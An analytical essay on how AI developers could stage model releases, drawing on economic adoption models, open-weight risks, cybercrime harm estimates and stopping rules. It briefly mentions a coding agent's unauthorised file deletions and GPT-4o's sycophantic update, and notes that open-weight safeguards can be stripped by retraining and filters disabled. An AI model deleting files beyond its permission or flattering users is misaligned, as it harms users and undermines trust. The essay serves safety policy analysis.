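In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but may one day cause a disaster. In their main example, a sector that is using the technology when the disaster happens has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

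People learn simply by waiting. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster has the same chance of striking in each year that it has not struck yet, so every quiet year is a little reassuring. After t quiet years, the chance that the technology is dangerous is

Pe^(−λt) / (Pe^(−λt) + 1 − P)

P is the initial chance of danger, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if the danger is real. In the example, P is 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average. The chance of danger falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

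The best policy is to let sectors adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The paper's formula implies that about 3% of sectors should use the technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. If the technology made the economy grow faster still, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster, and a few years' delay is a small loss compared with enormous future gains.

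These long waits depend heavily on how slowly people learn. If a dangerous technology typically caused its disaster within two years instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after 11 or 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

### Learning only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it, not by waiting. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who use it.

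The table applies both ways of learning to Gans's model. Each entry is the share of people who should use the technology in the first period. Using the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. In the last two columns, if the technology is harmful, people have a 50% chance of discovering this in the first period whether or not anyone uses it.

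| Chance that it is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from time, reversible | Learning from time, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Two of the solutions printed in Gans's 2024 draft do not follow from his own equations, apparently because of slips in the algebra, so these figures come from the equations.)

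If people can't learn from using the technology, everyone should use it when the chance of harm is below 25%, and nobody should when it is higher. Learning from use makes a bigger risk worth taking, as long as people can stop. At a 35% chance of harm, they should expect to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second from what they learn.

Irreversibility makes caution more attractive whether people can learn only from use or can learn by waiting, but the two assumptions still lead to different recommendations. At a 20% chance of harm, 69% of people should start at once under the first assumption, and none should under the second.

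### Which assumption fits AI models

Red-teaming and replays of old conversations can reveal failures in AI models before release, but extra time helps only if someone uses it to do this work. Other failures appear only when people use the product in unexpected ways, as spammers did with GPT-3. Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss how people's behaviour changes once a product is in wide use. A new social media algorithm, for instance, might seem harmless at first but affect behaviour more broadly after release. A delay without users would reveal little about such failures.

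In Gans's model, if a release can be reversed, the best choice is to release to everyone or to nobody, so a small first stage is never best. He assumes that the chance of learning rises in proportion to use. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the developer learns most from the first testers, so a small test can be best.

A small test can be enough to reveal a rare failure. A test of 30,000 uses already has a 95% chance of revealing a one-in-10,000 failure, so doubling its size adds less than five percentage points. Gans's assumption suits faults that appear only at large scale, such as the overloads that small canary deployments miss. Even so, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

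### Releases that nobody can undo

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test is useless if the first release is irreversible, because its result cannot change anything. The regulator can then only allow or forbid the system based on what it expects beforehand. But the release of an open-weight model becomes irreversible only when the developer publishes the weights. If the developer first offers the model on its own servers, it can still reverse that release.

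Another stage matters more before a weight release than before a hosted one, because the developer can't recall copies of the weights. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and another stage would find the fault half the time. The stage then prevents the harm in one release out of 20. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after the fault has done 40 units of damage, the stage prevents 2 units on average. If the developer releases the weights and the fault eventually does 1,000 units of damage, the stage prevents 50. If the delay itself does 10 units of harm, the stage is worthwhile only before the weight release.

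*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update with the previous version, but has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

A stage before a weight release also has to show what people will do with the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters and train it further. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods meant to make safeguards permanent withstand only several hundred steps of such training. Yet they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

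One useful stage is to let outsiders retrain the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer would not normally want to restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse. A developer could also give users part of the model and keep the rest on a server, but nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

A release stage is unlikely to prevent misuse that the developer does not test for, and Stable Diffusion appears to be an example. Stability AI ran a beta test before officially releasing the model's weights in August 2022. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no report that the test had included red-teaming for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Versions of the model became common tools for making such images, including images of children.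 The release included a filter for explicit content, but users could easily disable it.

OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, as a hosted service four months earlier. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it for this kind of abuse on a large scale. OpenAI had also removed explicit images from the training data, so hosting was not the only difference. An open-weight developer can do the same, but only before release.

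### Failures that must not happen once

Some catastrophic risks show up in a stage only if the catastrophe happens. Suppose a model would enable a catastrophe once in 100 million uses. A stage of one million uses would have a 99% chance of passing without one, so that result would be almost no evidence that the model is safe. A full release with a billion uses would still almost certainly lead to a catastrophe.

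Slow adoption works better in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a disaster does less damage if fewer sectors use the technology. But an engineered pandemic could be just as bad whether the AI model that helped cause it had 1,000 users or 100 million.

A small stage can still be worthwhile if testers look for warning signs, such as partly useful answers to dangerous requests. The Gumbel-tail method can turn these signs into a forecast. A small stage can also help if defenders install protection before attackers get an equivalent model, which is the condition *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives for a head start.

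### Does a small advance need its own stage?

Most new models are only slightly better than those people already use, so they arguably add few new dangers and gain little from a staged release. A developer might hardly need stages if it measured dangerous abilities well, left a margin for error, made its models resistant to jailbreaks and monitored their use.

This argument assumes that the new model has no faults that wider testing would find. GPT-4o's sycophantic update revised an existing model without a leap in ability, but it still needed a better release stage than it got. The argument also does not apply to open-weight models, because their developers can no longer monitor use. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed that few developers do everything else well enough to make stages unnecessary.

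The advances of 2026 weaken the argument further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April, averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished the attack twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times.

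Small gains in reliability at each step can sharply raise a model's success on long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time completes the attack in 19% of attempts. At 98.5% per step, it completes the attack in 62% of attempts. A developer that measured only single-step success would see a small improvement.

Progress was also unusually fast. Anterola and colleagues used an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score on it rose by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at a rate of about 44 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026. Developers therefore have good reason to give every new model at least a short stage, and to lengthen it if tests show a large jump in a dangerous skill.

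### Estimating the harm from wider access

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much extra cybercrime a model like Mythos Preview would cause under different kinds of access. For each of ten types of attack, they multiply the number of additional attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They add up the results and adjust for how much attackers could use the model compared with ordinary public access.

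| Access | Assumed use by attackers, compared with public access | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted customers | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | almost none | under $0.01 billion |

The $1 billion benchmark for these figures comes from a California law, SB 53, which uses it for the damage from a single incident rather than a whole year. Only the figures for trusted access and internal use fall below it.

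This ranking depends largely on the middle column, whose numbers Anterola and colleagues describe as their own uncited assumptions. The figure for trusted customers is low mostly because they assume that screening keeps out more than 99% of ordinary criminals. If attackers got 2% as much use from trusted access as from public access, the estimate would be about $1.4 billion, which is above the threshold.

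The result also depends little on the model's hacking ability. If the model could never finish the simulated attack, the estimate for public access would still be about $50 billion, nearly all of it from common crimes such as phishing. A much weaker model would also be far over the threshold, so the method is little help in deciding which models need another stage.

The estimates leave out any benefits to defenders, which a head start is meant to provide. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra harm from less skilled attackers, the public figure would fall to about $31 billion. Even if harm on this scale occurred, it would be hard to confirm because the total cost of cybercrime is so uncertain. The estimate they use, $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

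The paper is more useful as a list of what to measure. An independent auditor could measure how often impostors pass a developer's screening, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over approved accounts. Those results could replace the assumptions in the middle column. A stage with trusted customers is a good time to collect this data.

### What to settle before a stage begins

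A developer can learn much more from a stage if it decides beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent and will tolerate one unauthorised deletion of files per 50,000 tasks. At that rate, a stage of 150,000 tasks would produce three deletions on average, so the company could promise to pause at the seventh. The chance of a needless pause is about 3% if the true rate is exactly at the limit, and the chance of a pause rises to more than 99% if the rate is five times as high.

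This plan works only with the right mix of users. Suppose that the agent deletes files only for people who give it full access to their computers, and that these people make up 10% of the public but 1% of the early users. At the higher rate, the stage would produce 1.5 deletions on average instead of 15, and the chance of a pause would fall to about one in 1,000. The company would also need early users who try to get past the safeguards, such as red-teamers paid for every jailbreak they find.

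The plan also needs a minimum duration, because a popular agent might complete 150,000 tasks in an afternoon. If the harm also occurs without the agent, the plan needs a comparison group too, like the areas that received the malaria vaccine RTS,S later.

A stopping rule needs care even when it is set in advance, as in the rotavirus vaccine trial REST. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate on the simulated attack is reliably above zero. They sensibly propose fixing the number of attempts and the computing budget, because models do better with a larger budget. But the lower confidence limit they chose rises above zero after a single success, so the rule gives no extra protection against a decision based on one lucky attempt, which they wanted to avoid.

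Somebody also has to decide what happens when a stage ends. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a regulator decides, because the developer counts only part of the harm. If the developer decides instead, it can at least publish the plan beforehand and the results afterwards, including how many people used the product and for how long. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether a stage with no reported failures was large enough to find any.

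### What companies and laws require

Company policies cover some of these points. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's December 2025 review of 12 AI developers' published safety policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, nine specified how often to run evaluations, and all 12 had some mechanism for accountability. None of these elements specifies how much use a stage must include, who the users must be or how long the stage must last.

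Written policies also do not predict very well how cautious a company will be. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy had a threshold for hacking ability, and GPT-5.5 crossed it, which led to extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, yet the company restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly. No written rule required the restriction or would have stopped Anthropic from ending it a week later.

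OpenAI's reviews before each new stage and Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait are stricter, but both companies still judge their own results.

So far, the law puts little pressure on developers to add a stage. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, while the United States relies more on liability after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks, but Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a company only for failing to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promises no minimum stage can therefore skip one without breaking that rule.
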